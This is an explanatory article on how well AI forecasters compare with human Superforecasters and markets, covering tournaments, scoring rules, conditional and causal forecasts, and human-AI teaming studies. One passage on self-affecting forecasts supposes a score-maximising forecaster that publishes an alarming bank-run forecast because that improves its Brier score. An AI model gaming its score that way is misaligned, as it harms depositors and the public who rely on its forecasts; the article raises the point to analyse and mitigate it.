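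The institute also cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the statistical method linking those questions to current ones becomes less reliable over time. Rankings could change as more questions resolved. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped, so the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from Superforecasters in autumn 2026 but had not published any results by 4 December.

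### Professionals against bots

For each contest, Metaculus has a team of ten Pro Forecasters make new forecasts on a random sample of the questions in a larger bot tournament. It selects Pros for their accuracy on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The ten bots that do best on the other questions form the bot team, so a bot can't earn its place through lucky answers on the questions used to compare the two teams.

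For yes-or-no questions, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros, respectively, gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. If every question were yes-or-no, an average of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 0.66 instead of 0.80.

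| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

The Pros led in all six contests, and in three of the first four the lead was too large to explain by chance. The bots showed no clear improvement over those four quarters. By spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the bots had almost certainly gained on the Pros. Wilson (2026) points out in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the small change from spring to summer could easily be noise.

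A single question can decide a contest this close. The spring average covers 99 questions. If the Pros give an event a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points on that question. That lowers their average by 2.3 points, which is more than the spring gap.

The Pros did better against the bots individually than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer, four of the ten did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The teams still nearly tied in spring, possibly because the bots gained more from pooling their forecasts. The Pros had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, so averaging their forecasts probably added little because each one already included much of what the group knew by the deadline.

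### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, and people compete directly with bots. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million in total. With hundreds of entrants, though, the winner probably also had some luck.

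The Cup is weaker evidence about top human forecasters than the Pro contests, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Its scoring also rewards forecasts for how close they are and for how long, which favours entrants who forecast early, cover every question and keep updating. A bot can do all of this without getting tired. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130, but only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was in the lower half of that group. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, compares results like these to exhibition matches.

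### Why the results differ

The contests measure different things, so in 2026 one AI could win the Cup, another could match Superforecasters on ForecastBench, and the Pros could still finish slightly ahead of the bots.

The comparisons took place at different times. The Pros' large leads date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, before most developers had access to the models and scaffolds of 2026. ForecastBench compares 2026 systems with people who answered in 2024. Only the two latest Pro contests and the recent Cups compare current bots with current people.

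The human forecasts used for comparison also vary. ForecastBench uses the median of 39 people, the Pro contests use a team that confers, and the Cup uses hundreds of separate individuals. A reader made this point in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post, *How well can large language models predict the future*. The median of a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members, so a single AI that matches the median would beat most of the Superforecasters individually. However, Cassi's system is also a kind of crowd, because it combines several models.

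ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and half of them come from data series. In Metaculus's spring tournament, people wrote the questions, and 44% of the questions required a number or a choice among several options. Metaculus also uses a logarithmic score in the Pro contests, which is harsher than ForecastBench's scoring, so a bot that occasionally misreads a question could do well on ForecastBench and badly against the Pros.

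Cassi's bot came sixth in the spring tournament, in the season when nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. Within weeks of that tournament, Cassi's ForecastBench entry was on its way to outranking the Superforecasters on market questions. The two versions may have differed, but the results suggest that how well an AI forecaster compares with people depends about as much on the contest as on the system.

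Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions. "Equal" is a fair description of the evidence. AI forecasters did beat top humans in the Cup, but the summer Pro contest, whose results came out a few weeks after his post, doesn't support the claim that they do better.

### The objection to the 2024 baseline

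The sharpest criticism of the July claim was Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. The company grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's forecasting project and sells Superforecasters' predictions. It has a commercial reason to deny that a cheap program can replace them, but its arguments still need an answer.

Good Judgment mainly objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made in July 2024. Those Superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their numbers as news arrives. Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions demand much judgement. Sports databases and climate records would provide much of the information needed to answer two of the institute's own examples: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest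 July on record.

Superforecasters raised similar doubts in an earlier survey by the institute, published in February 2026 and summarised in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The median Superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Some Superforecasters added that this wouldn't mean much, because so many systems enter that one was bound to pass the human score by luck.

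The complaint about teamwork is persuasive because Good Judgment's customers pay for forecasts from a team that keeps working on a question, and ForecastBench has never tested that. The Metaculus contests come closer to testing this, because the Pros confer and the human forecasts are always new. The bots have almost caught up in those contests. But the Pros submit short-range forecasts within three days, so the contests don't show how well people do when they follow a question for months.

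The effect of the baseline's age is harder to assess. The Superforecasters' skill has probably not changed much in two years, though they too can now use AI for research. The larger risk is that the difficulty adjustment assumes beating the market by a given margin was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If market prices have become more accurate since then, the adjustment understates the AI systems' performance. It overstates their performance if the newer questions come from less carefully priced markets. Dominus checked one possible distortion, which is that forecasters tend to do better against the price when the market is uncertain. Correcting for the mix of questions the Superforecasters happened to get changed their score by only 0.0006. A new round of human forecasts would give a better comparison than any such correction.

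### What it takes to beat a market price

Good Judgment also asks whether AI systems make their own forecasts on market questions or just adjust the price they are shown. In an earlier ForecastBench test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. The Superforecasters also had the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so copying does not give AI an unfair advantage over them. But it makes a good score on market questions weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it appears.

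A forecaster can correctly judge that a market price is too low and still score worse than the market by overcorrecting. Suppose the market price implies a 60% probability and an AI forecasts 70%. If the true probability is t, the AI's expected Brier score is (0.7 − t)² + t(1 − t) and the market's is (0.6 − t)² + t(1 − t). Lower scores are better, and the AI's is lower only if t is above 0.65, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If t is between 0.60 and 0.65, the price is too low, but the AI would still do better by copying it.

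Even a real advantage can take hundreds of questions to detect. Suppose the AI says 70% whenever the market says 60%, and the events do happen 70% of the time. The AI's Brier score is then better than the market's by 0.01 on average, but on any single question it is either 0.07 better, if the event happens, or 0.13 worse, if it doesn't. It would take more than 300 independent questions to distinguish that average advantage from chance at the usual 5% level, and the Superforecasters' record on ForecastBench has 57.

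Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries in this way. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system (p = 0.004 without the correction) and the Superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) came close to being significantly better.

The calculation compares the 442 with the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes them as worse than the price they were shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate, so a comparison with the older price is fairer to the entrants. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by submitting the older price.

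Dominus also argues that Cassi and the Superforecasters need no correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This works for the Superforecasters, who would have been the obvious comparison whatever their score. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for having the top score on the same leaderboard, and the top score among hundreds of entries is usually partly due to luck.

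The benchmark's own simple models provide a cleaner test because the institute runs each one with and without the market price. They typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than forecasting 0.5 every time, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse. However, these models have no access to news. A system that does its own research may do better, and the AIA Forecaster's small live test provides weak evidence of this.

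A forecast can be useful even when it is no more accurate than the market price. Combining the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with market prices produced more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, and many questions have no market.

Good Judgment claims that its forecasters beat markets, but its examples involve few forecasts. One is a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. Good Judgment says that an AI system matched the market, largely by consulting market-based trackers, and that Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The US central bank makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen.

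The other example is Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On the eve of the election, Good Judgment's forecasts for 16 races averaged a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. About three quarters of the gap came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where Good Judgment gave the winning Democrats a better chance than the market did. Races in the same election tend to swing together, so anyone who had leaned slightly more towards the Democrats than the market did would have beaten it that night. The 16 races are therefore much weaker evidence of skill than 16 unrelated questions would be.

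AI may also make markets harder to beat. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, predicts in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News) that AI systems will soon dominate trading on popular prediction markets. If that happens, prices will already reflect much of what a good AI forecaster can find out, and a system that only matches the price may be very accurate.

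### Why trading profits are weak evidence

Trading profit is also an imperfect measure of forecasting accuracy. A trader can profit by disagreeing with the market and being right, but the result depends on luck, the size of the bets, fees, and finding someone willing to trade at the quoted price as well.

Lucky traders are most likely to appear at the top of a list of returns. The Preseen founder who turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi had the sixth-best return in the site's history, according to the Hindustan Times. Someone betting at fair odds with no skill has at most a 35 in 1.94 million chance of doing this, or about 1 in 55,000. If a million people tried it, up to 18 would succeed on average. Preseen's third place in the spring Cup suggests that its founders do have skill, but nobody knows how many people have tried to make returns like this. FutureSearch reported a smaller gain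 of 6% on $100,000 between June and early September, which would not be unusual for an ordinary investment in a good quarter.

Bet sizes can make forecasts look better or worse than they are. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup. It calculated that 68% of them would have ended with more money if they had made the same forecasts but sized their bets to match their stated probabilities. The company also reports that in 24% of bets, the agents bet against the outcome they thought most likely. This can be sensible, although the company presents it as an apparent mistake. If an agent gives a team a 60% chance of winning and the market price implies 70%, the agent should expect to profit by betting against the team.

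## Forecasts for choices, distant events and AI progress

A better forecast helps a decision-maker only if it changes the decision, whereas tournament scores improve with accuracy on any question. The health ministry's vaccine costs 10 million and would avert a loss of 100 million in an outbreak, so the ministry should buy it if the probability of an outbreak is above 10%. If a better forecast lowers the ministry's estimate from 40% to 30%, the ministry still buys the vaccine and gains nothing from the forecast. If the estimate falls from 12% to 6%, the ministry doesn't buy the vaccine and is 4 million better off on average.

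The Brier score ranks these two improvements in the opposite order. Forecasting 40% when the true chance is 30% worsens the expected score by 0.1², or 0.01, while forecasting 12% when the true chance is 6% worsens it by only 0.0036. A developer could therefore move up a leaderboard by making corrections that would not change any of a customer's decisions.

The ministry can use the same reasoning to work out what a forecast is worth before receiving it. Suppose its own estimate is 12%, and it expects a good AI forecaster to give either 6% (with probability two thirds) or 24% (one third). Without the forecast, it would buy, at a cost of 10 million. With the forecast, it would buy only if the answer were 24%, and its average cost would fall to about 7.3 million. It should therefore pay up to 2.7 million for the forecast. If its own estimate were 40% and the forecast could only change that to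 30% or 50%, the forecast would be worth nothing, because the ministry would buy either way.

Capped forecasts are also a problem when the threshold for acting is low. Some bots never give a probability below 5%, which has little effect on their tournament scores. But if a precaution costs 1 million and averts a loss of 100 million, the threshold is 1%, so these bots would recommend the precaution every time.

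The 100 million in the ministry's calculation is a forecast of how much harm the vaccine would prevent. If the vaccine prevented only half that much, the threshold would double to 20%. The ministry therefore needs to know what effect its own action would have as well as how likely the outbreak is.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. People can easily mistake it for a causal forecast, which gives the probability of the first event if someone made the second happen and left everything before it unchanged.

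Suppose the economy is already bad with probability 0.4. Party A wins the election with probability 0.7 if the economy is bad and 0.3 if it isn't. A recession follows with probability 0.5 if the economy is bad and 0.1 if it isn't, whoever wins. The table shows what would happen on average in 1,000 such elections.

| Economy before the election | A wins | Recessions after A wins | Rival wins | Recessions after rival wins |
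| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 280 | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| Not bad | 180 | 18 | 420 | 42 |
| Total | 460 | 158 (34%) | 540 | 102 (19%) |

The conditional forecasts of a recession are 34% if A wins and 19% if its rival wins. Both are correct, but a voter who took them as advice would vote against A for no reason. Recessions follow A's victories more often only because A tends to win when the economy is already bad. The causal forecast is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%, for either winner.

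Looking at the rows separately removes the illusion, because the chance of recession is 50% after either result in a bad economy and 10% after either result otherwise. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that people he spoke to at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested something similar. An AI forecaster could make estimates for every combination of, say, ten yes-or-no background conditions and compare the two winners within each. That makes 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a program. At least one company tries something like this, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

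The method depends on choosing the right conditions. If the forecaster leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy, part of the misleading correlation remains. Including too many conditions can also hide a real effect. For example, if A caused recessions by raising taxes, comparing only cases with the same taxes after the election would miss it.

There is little evidence on how well AI forecasters handle even ordinary conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on such questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on other questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional question means. The people he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse at these questions than top Superforecasters, and would not guess how it compared with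 an average intelligent person. The institute is working on a better measurement.

Several start-ups already sell conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that Cassi, whose system led ForecastBench in July, replied to Alexander's post that it was confident in its conditional forecasts and was supplying them to paying institutions. Customers cannot easily check how accurate such forecasts are. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, a company must make about 1,000 forecasts to get 100 that anyone can score. Causal forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody observes what would have happened if, for example, the other party had won an election.

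### An experiment in a replayable game

An experimenter can go back in a computer game and change one thing. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports the first results. Computer players played to turn 60. Language models then read a report of the position and answered questions about later turns, up to turn 270. One question was whether Komi, a civilisation with 19 cities, would have more than 25 by turn 240.

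To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied a saved game, changed one fact and played on. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model forecast the outcome with and without information about the change. All nine models did better on average with that information, by 0.029 to 0.057 points for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

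These gains show that the models usually adjusted in a useful direction, but not that they accurately estimated the size of the effect, which a decision-maker would need to know. The researchers also scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so some of the difference between the original game and the changed one may be luck. They propose replaying each position many times and comparing forecasts with how often the event happens.

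A control experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, is harder to interpret. When Lee and colleagues added a condition that changed nothing, the model's Brier score, where lower is better, barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. When they told it about the republic, the score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But the response made its forecasts much worse, and the paper does not explain how this fits with the gains in the main pilot.

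Lee and colleagues call the causal part a demonstration. They have not yet released the conditional questions, which would be based on which events occur together across many unaltered games. Until they do, researchers cannot use the game to test whether a model confuses the two kinds of forecast, as the voter in the election example would.

Even the ordinary forecasts were poor at long range. The nine models averaged 0.205 on yes-or-no questions about turn 90, but 0.264 on questions about turn 270, which is worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would have scored. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading does not explain this. In a small pilot, ten members of the public forecast quantities such as numbers of cities, and their pooled forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

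Alexander thinks Freeciv may show how much accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions, even though the real world is harder to predict. That assumption may not hold, because Freeciv has fixed rules and scripted computer opponents. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to worlds with adaptable, humanlike opponents.

### Distant events and rare disasters

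Researchers have no quick way to score forecasts about the 2040s. Alexander got an AI forecast of a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040. It can't be given a Brier score until then, and a single score will be little evidence of the forecaster's skill. Developers have good reasons to prefer questions that resolve sooner. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), for instance, describes a benchmark of 30 questions a day that resolve the next day, so a team can judge a new method within two or three days.

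Skill at short-range forecasting may not transfer to long-range questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests that short-range forecasters pick up habits that mislead them at long range, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think. Metaculus encourages a similar habit in its prompt for bots. Suppose a law has a 2% chance of being repealed in any month. A forecaster who always expects it to survive the month will be right 98% of the time, but the law has less than a 1% chance of surviving 20 years.

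Alexander knows of one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but its forecasters were people. For AI, he would most like to see an experiment with a model that has no knowledge of modern events. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also recommends building models with strict historical cutoffs. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1950, ask it about 1975 and score thousands of forecasts the same afternoon. They could then measure how fast accuracy falls as the time horizon grows, and whether advice to expect slow change improves or worsens 25-year forecasts.

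Such a test would have weaknesses. There is less old text than new, so the model would probably be less capable than current ones. A preface added later to an old book could leak the answers. The people writing the questions would know which subjects turned out to matter, and might ask about oil prices more often than someone in 1950 would have. All the questions would also come from the same history, so a single war could decide hundreds of answers.

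Rare disasters give researchers too few outcomes to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the first is right. The second still gets a slightly better score in every year without a catastrophe, and there is a 61% chance that 50 years will pass without one. If the second were right, that chance would be 95%, which is only about 1.6 times as high, so even 50 years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for the second forecast. Yet the choice of forecast can change a decision. If protection costs 1 million a year and averts a loss of 200 million, it is worth buying when the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%, so the first forecast justifies buying it and the second does not.

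*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction do not come from any validated method, and that a government which imposes burdens on people must be able to justify its estimates to them. The essay does not object to forecasting in general. Its argument is a good reason to distrust a single figure, but a government that takes no precautions is still acting as if the probability were too low to justify them. It can at least check whether its decision would be the same across the whole range of estimates that informed people give.

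Another approach is to look for earlier events that would reveal something about the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method, which it calls conditional trees, to develop questions about risks from advanced AI, interviewing 24 people between 2022 and 2023. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster by 2100 a 2% chance, which would rise to 6% if a warning sign appeared by 2030 and fall to 1% if it didn't. A government that would act only if the risk reached 3% would have reason to watch for that sign. People can score a forecast of the warning sign in 2030, but the 6% and the 1% remain as hard to check as the original 2%.

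### Growth that suddenly stops

Simulated and historical data can supply some of the missing examples of disasters. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used both in *Is Capability a Liability?* and found that more capable models sometimes make worse forecasts. The models forecast a range of outcomes instead of answering yes or no. For weekly measles cases, for example, each model gave five figures, including a 90th percentile, which the true number should exceed only one time in ten.

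Suppose two models both give an 80% chance of more than 500 cases, but the first puts its 90th percentile at 5,000 and the second at 50,000. If 1,000 cases occur, both get a Brier score of 0.04 on the yes-or-no question. A score for the whole range also adds a penalty of a tenth of the amount by which the 90th percentile exceeds the outcome, which is 400 for the first model and 4,900 for the second.

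Among 28 models forecasting the game Freeciv, the more capable ones gave better ranges for turn 90 (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones for turn 270 (−0.42). The more capable models still did better on yes-or-no questions. Merrill and colleagues traced the reversal to the models' 90th-percentile forecasts. Capable models recognised accelerating growth and extended it further, so they overshot more when that growth did not continue.

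To test whether accelerating growth was responsible, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until public health measures brought them down. More capable models again did worse (−0.62), but they did better in a comparison series with steady growth and similar crashes (0.61).

The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the crash, and hyperinflation. But Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because the growth had stopped. Even a forecaster who gave a sensible chance of further growth would score badly on cases where it never continued. Their measles test is fairer because it covers all 1,339 usable state-level seasons in the United States from 1928 to 1962, mild or severe. More capable models forecast better than less capable ones two weeks ahead (0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

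The models in that test were given only unlabelled numbers, but a ministry would tell its forecaster what the numbers meant. When the researchers added a sentence explaining that the series tracked a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08, close to no relationship, among the models they could compare. Labels did not help with hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

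These were bare models with no access to news, and the researchers kept their reasoning to a minimum in most tests. A full AI forecaster that reads about a planned currency reform might do much better. But most contests between AI and people use yes-or-no questions, so a good result in them is little evidence that a system's worst-case figure for hospital beds is reliable.

### Underestimates of AI progress

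Forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake with AI itself, expecting too little growth. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, including Superforecasters and subject specialists. On the 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated AI progress.

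Language models scored much higher than either superforecasters or specialists expected on the tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than specialists did. Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology.

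The underestimates continued after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected it to be slower than it was, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

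According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. Alexander counts this as another underestimate, which assumes that the claimed solution is correct. Even AI's progress at forecasting seems to have come earlier than the median Superforecaster expected.

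Some of the experts Alexander consulted see nothing unusual in this. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and measures of AI ability tend to rise together, so surprises on ten related benchmarks would be little more evidence of bad forecasting than a surprise on one. On this view, forecasters made a single large error about the years 2022 to 2026 and should not expect to repeat it.

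Others think the method good forecasters normally use, starting from a base rate and adjusting it a little, fails in this field. Suppose an AI system could complete one-hour tasks a year ago and can complete eight-hour tasks now. A forecaster who expects the same gain next year will predict 15 hours, while one who expects the same rate of doubling will predict 64. People who trusted scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it, were more willing to predict the higher number.

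If forecasters had simply made a single error, they should correct it once the results come in, and then be too high about as often as too low. Todd's comparison counts against this explanation, because by March 2025 forecasters had seen AI beat many of the predictions from 2022, and most were still too low. But the comparison covers only two periods, and people are more likely to compile lists of forecasts after a surprise.

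Reasoning from first principles has not been a reliable solution either. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities by comparing the growth of computing power with the amount such a system might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says her premises were largely correct, including the importance of computing power, but argues that her central date in the 2050s was about 20 years too late. That gap is relative to more recent forecasts, and events have not yet settled which date is closer.

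Trend lines also work much better for some parts of AI forecasting than for others. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older set of predictions about AI. The technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, mostly came true, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI.

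An AI forecaster that extends exponential trends would have done well on AI benchmarks since 2022 and badly on measles at 20 weeks. Telling these cases apart requires some reason to expect growth to continue or stop, which past growth alone does not provide.

Users can't easily correct the bias with a prompt. The institute's experts told Alexander that when a user asks an AI forecaster to assume fast progress, it raises its numbers on everything related to AI without working out what would follow. It would be better to ask how a policy would turn out if extremely capable AI arrived by 2030, but answering that requires conditional forecasting, which nobody has yet shown these systems do well.

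### Forecasts that change what they predict

Every calculation so far has assumed that publishing a forecast does not affect the event, but publishing the probability of a bank run may affect whether one happens. Suppose that if the published figure is below 20%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. Otherwise, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Published forecasts of 10% and 99% would therefore both be accurate.

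The alarming forecast has the better expected Brier score (lower is better). A forecaster who publishes 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and one who publishes 99% has an expected score of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore does best by starting the run. The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected Brier score assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Developers who train a system on open questions can avoid this incentive by keeping the forecasts private until the questions resolve.

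Other forecasts lead people to prevent the predicted event. Suppose the ministry vaccinates whenever the published chance of an outbreak is 10% or more, and vaccination cuts the chance from 20% to 3%. No single published number can then be accurate, because a figure of 10% or more leads to vaccination and a true chance of 3%, while any lower figure leaves the true chance at 20%. The forecaster can instead publish two causal forecasts, 20% without vaccination and 3% with it, although only the one that matches the ministry's choice can be scored.

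That solution works when one institution makes the decision, but a bank has thousands of depositors who are each guessing what the others will do. Forethought thinks self-affecting forecasts will become a serious problem only once people trust AI forecasters very highly, and that this leaves plenty of time to prepare. A bank run may require less trust, because a depositor who thinks the forecast is nonsense still has a reason to withdraw her money if she expects other depositors to believe it.

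## What happens when people forecast with an AI

An official at the health ministry is more likely to read an AI's forecast of an outbreak and then settle on her own number than to compete with the AI. Her number may be better than the one she would have reached alone but still worse than the AI's. If the law requires a person to make the forecast, the ministry mainly needs to know whether the AI improves her forecasts. A ministry that could use the AI's number directly needs to know whether the official and the AI together forecast better than the better of the two alone.

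### Better than what?

In one experiment, an AI suggested answers to people who had to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs. The table shows how often the people and the AI each answered correctly.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy on hotel reviews by 14 points, but they still scored below the 73% they would have reached by accepting all of its answers. On the bird task, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

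The example comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review that pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

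Combinations of people and AI outperformed both when the people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the results for birds and hotel reviews.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models, so the same researchers built an automated review of experiments with generative AI. AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers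 checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results are close to those of the earlier review, which used almost entirely different studies.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so most experiments don't show whether users would have done better by accepting the AI's answer. It is also slightly unfair to compare the combination with the better of the person and the AI, because researchers pick the better one after seeing the scores, while a ministry must choose in advance.

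### A good adviser and a bad one

Neither review is specifically about forecasting. For *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited people online in November 2023 and asked them to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. These included the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December and the number of commercial flights on New Year's Eve. All 991 people in the analysis had a chatbot to consult.

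One group could consult a chatbot running GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models, instructed to reason like a Superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group had an older, weaker model, instructed not to give forecasts.

The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the truth and rescaled the errors to average them across questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good adviser and 0.64 with the bad one. The good adviser thus reduced errors by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

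A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, had a large effect on this comparison. Some people may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, a much smaller number. The bad adviser's users gave a median answer about 100,000 times higher than the others, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the good adviser reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues chose to run this analysis only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one.

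The bad adviser helped either way, possibly because many people had little idea how large the answers should be. When the researchers asked it directly about flights, its forecast was 46% too high, yet its users had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.39 in the control group. Even an estimate that far off can be very useful to someone who doesn't know whether there are ten thousand flights a day or a million.

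Bad advice was less useful on other questions. The bad adviser's own forecast for migrants was nearly six times the true number, and its users did barely better than the control group (0.68 against 0.71). On the rouble's exchange rate they did worse (0.78 against 0.67). Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder, which could explain the overall gain. They can't separate the two explanations, because the control group's chatbot was weaker and also did not give forecasts.

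The experiment doesn't show that a bad adviser would help the official. She probably knows roughly how many cases to expect, and a probability must be between 0 and 1, so she has less to learn about the size of the answer. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot and didn't test whether people with AI did better than the AI alone.

### Thirty crowdfunding projects

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well people, models and combinations of the two predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were raising money in autumn 2025, and all forecasters worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

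Each language model made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons they won. They also had 346 managers make three comparisons each, and combined these into a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, to make sure they had no help from AI.

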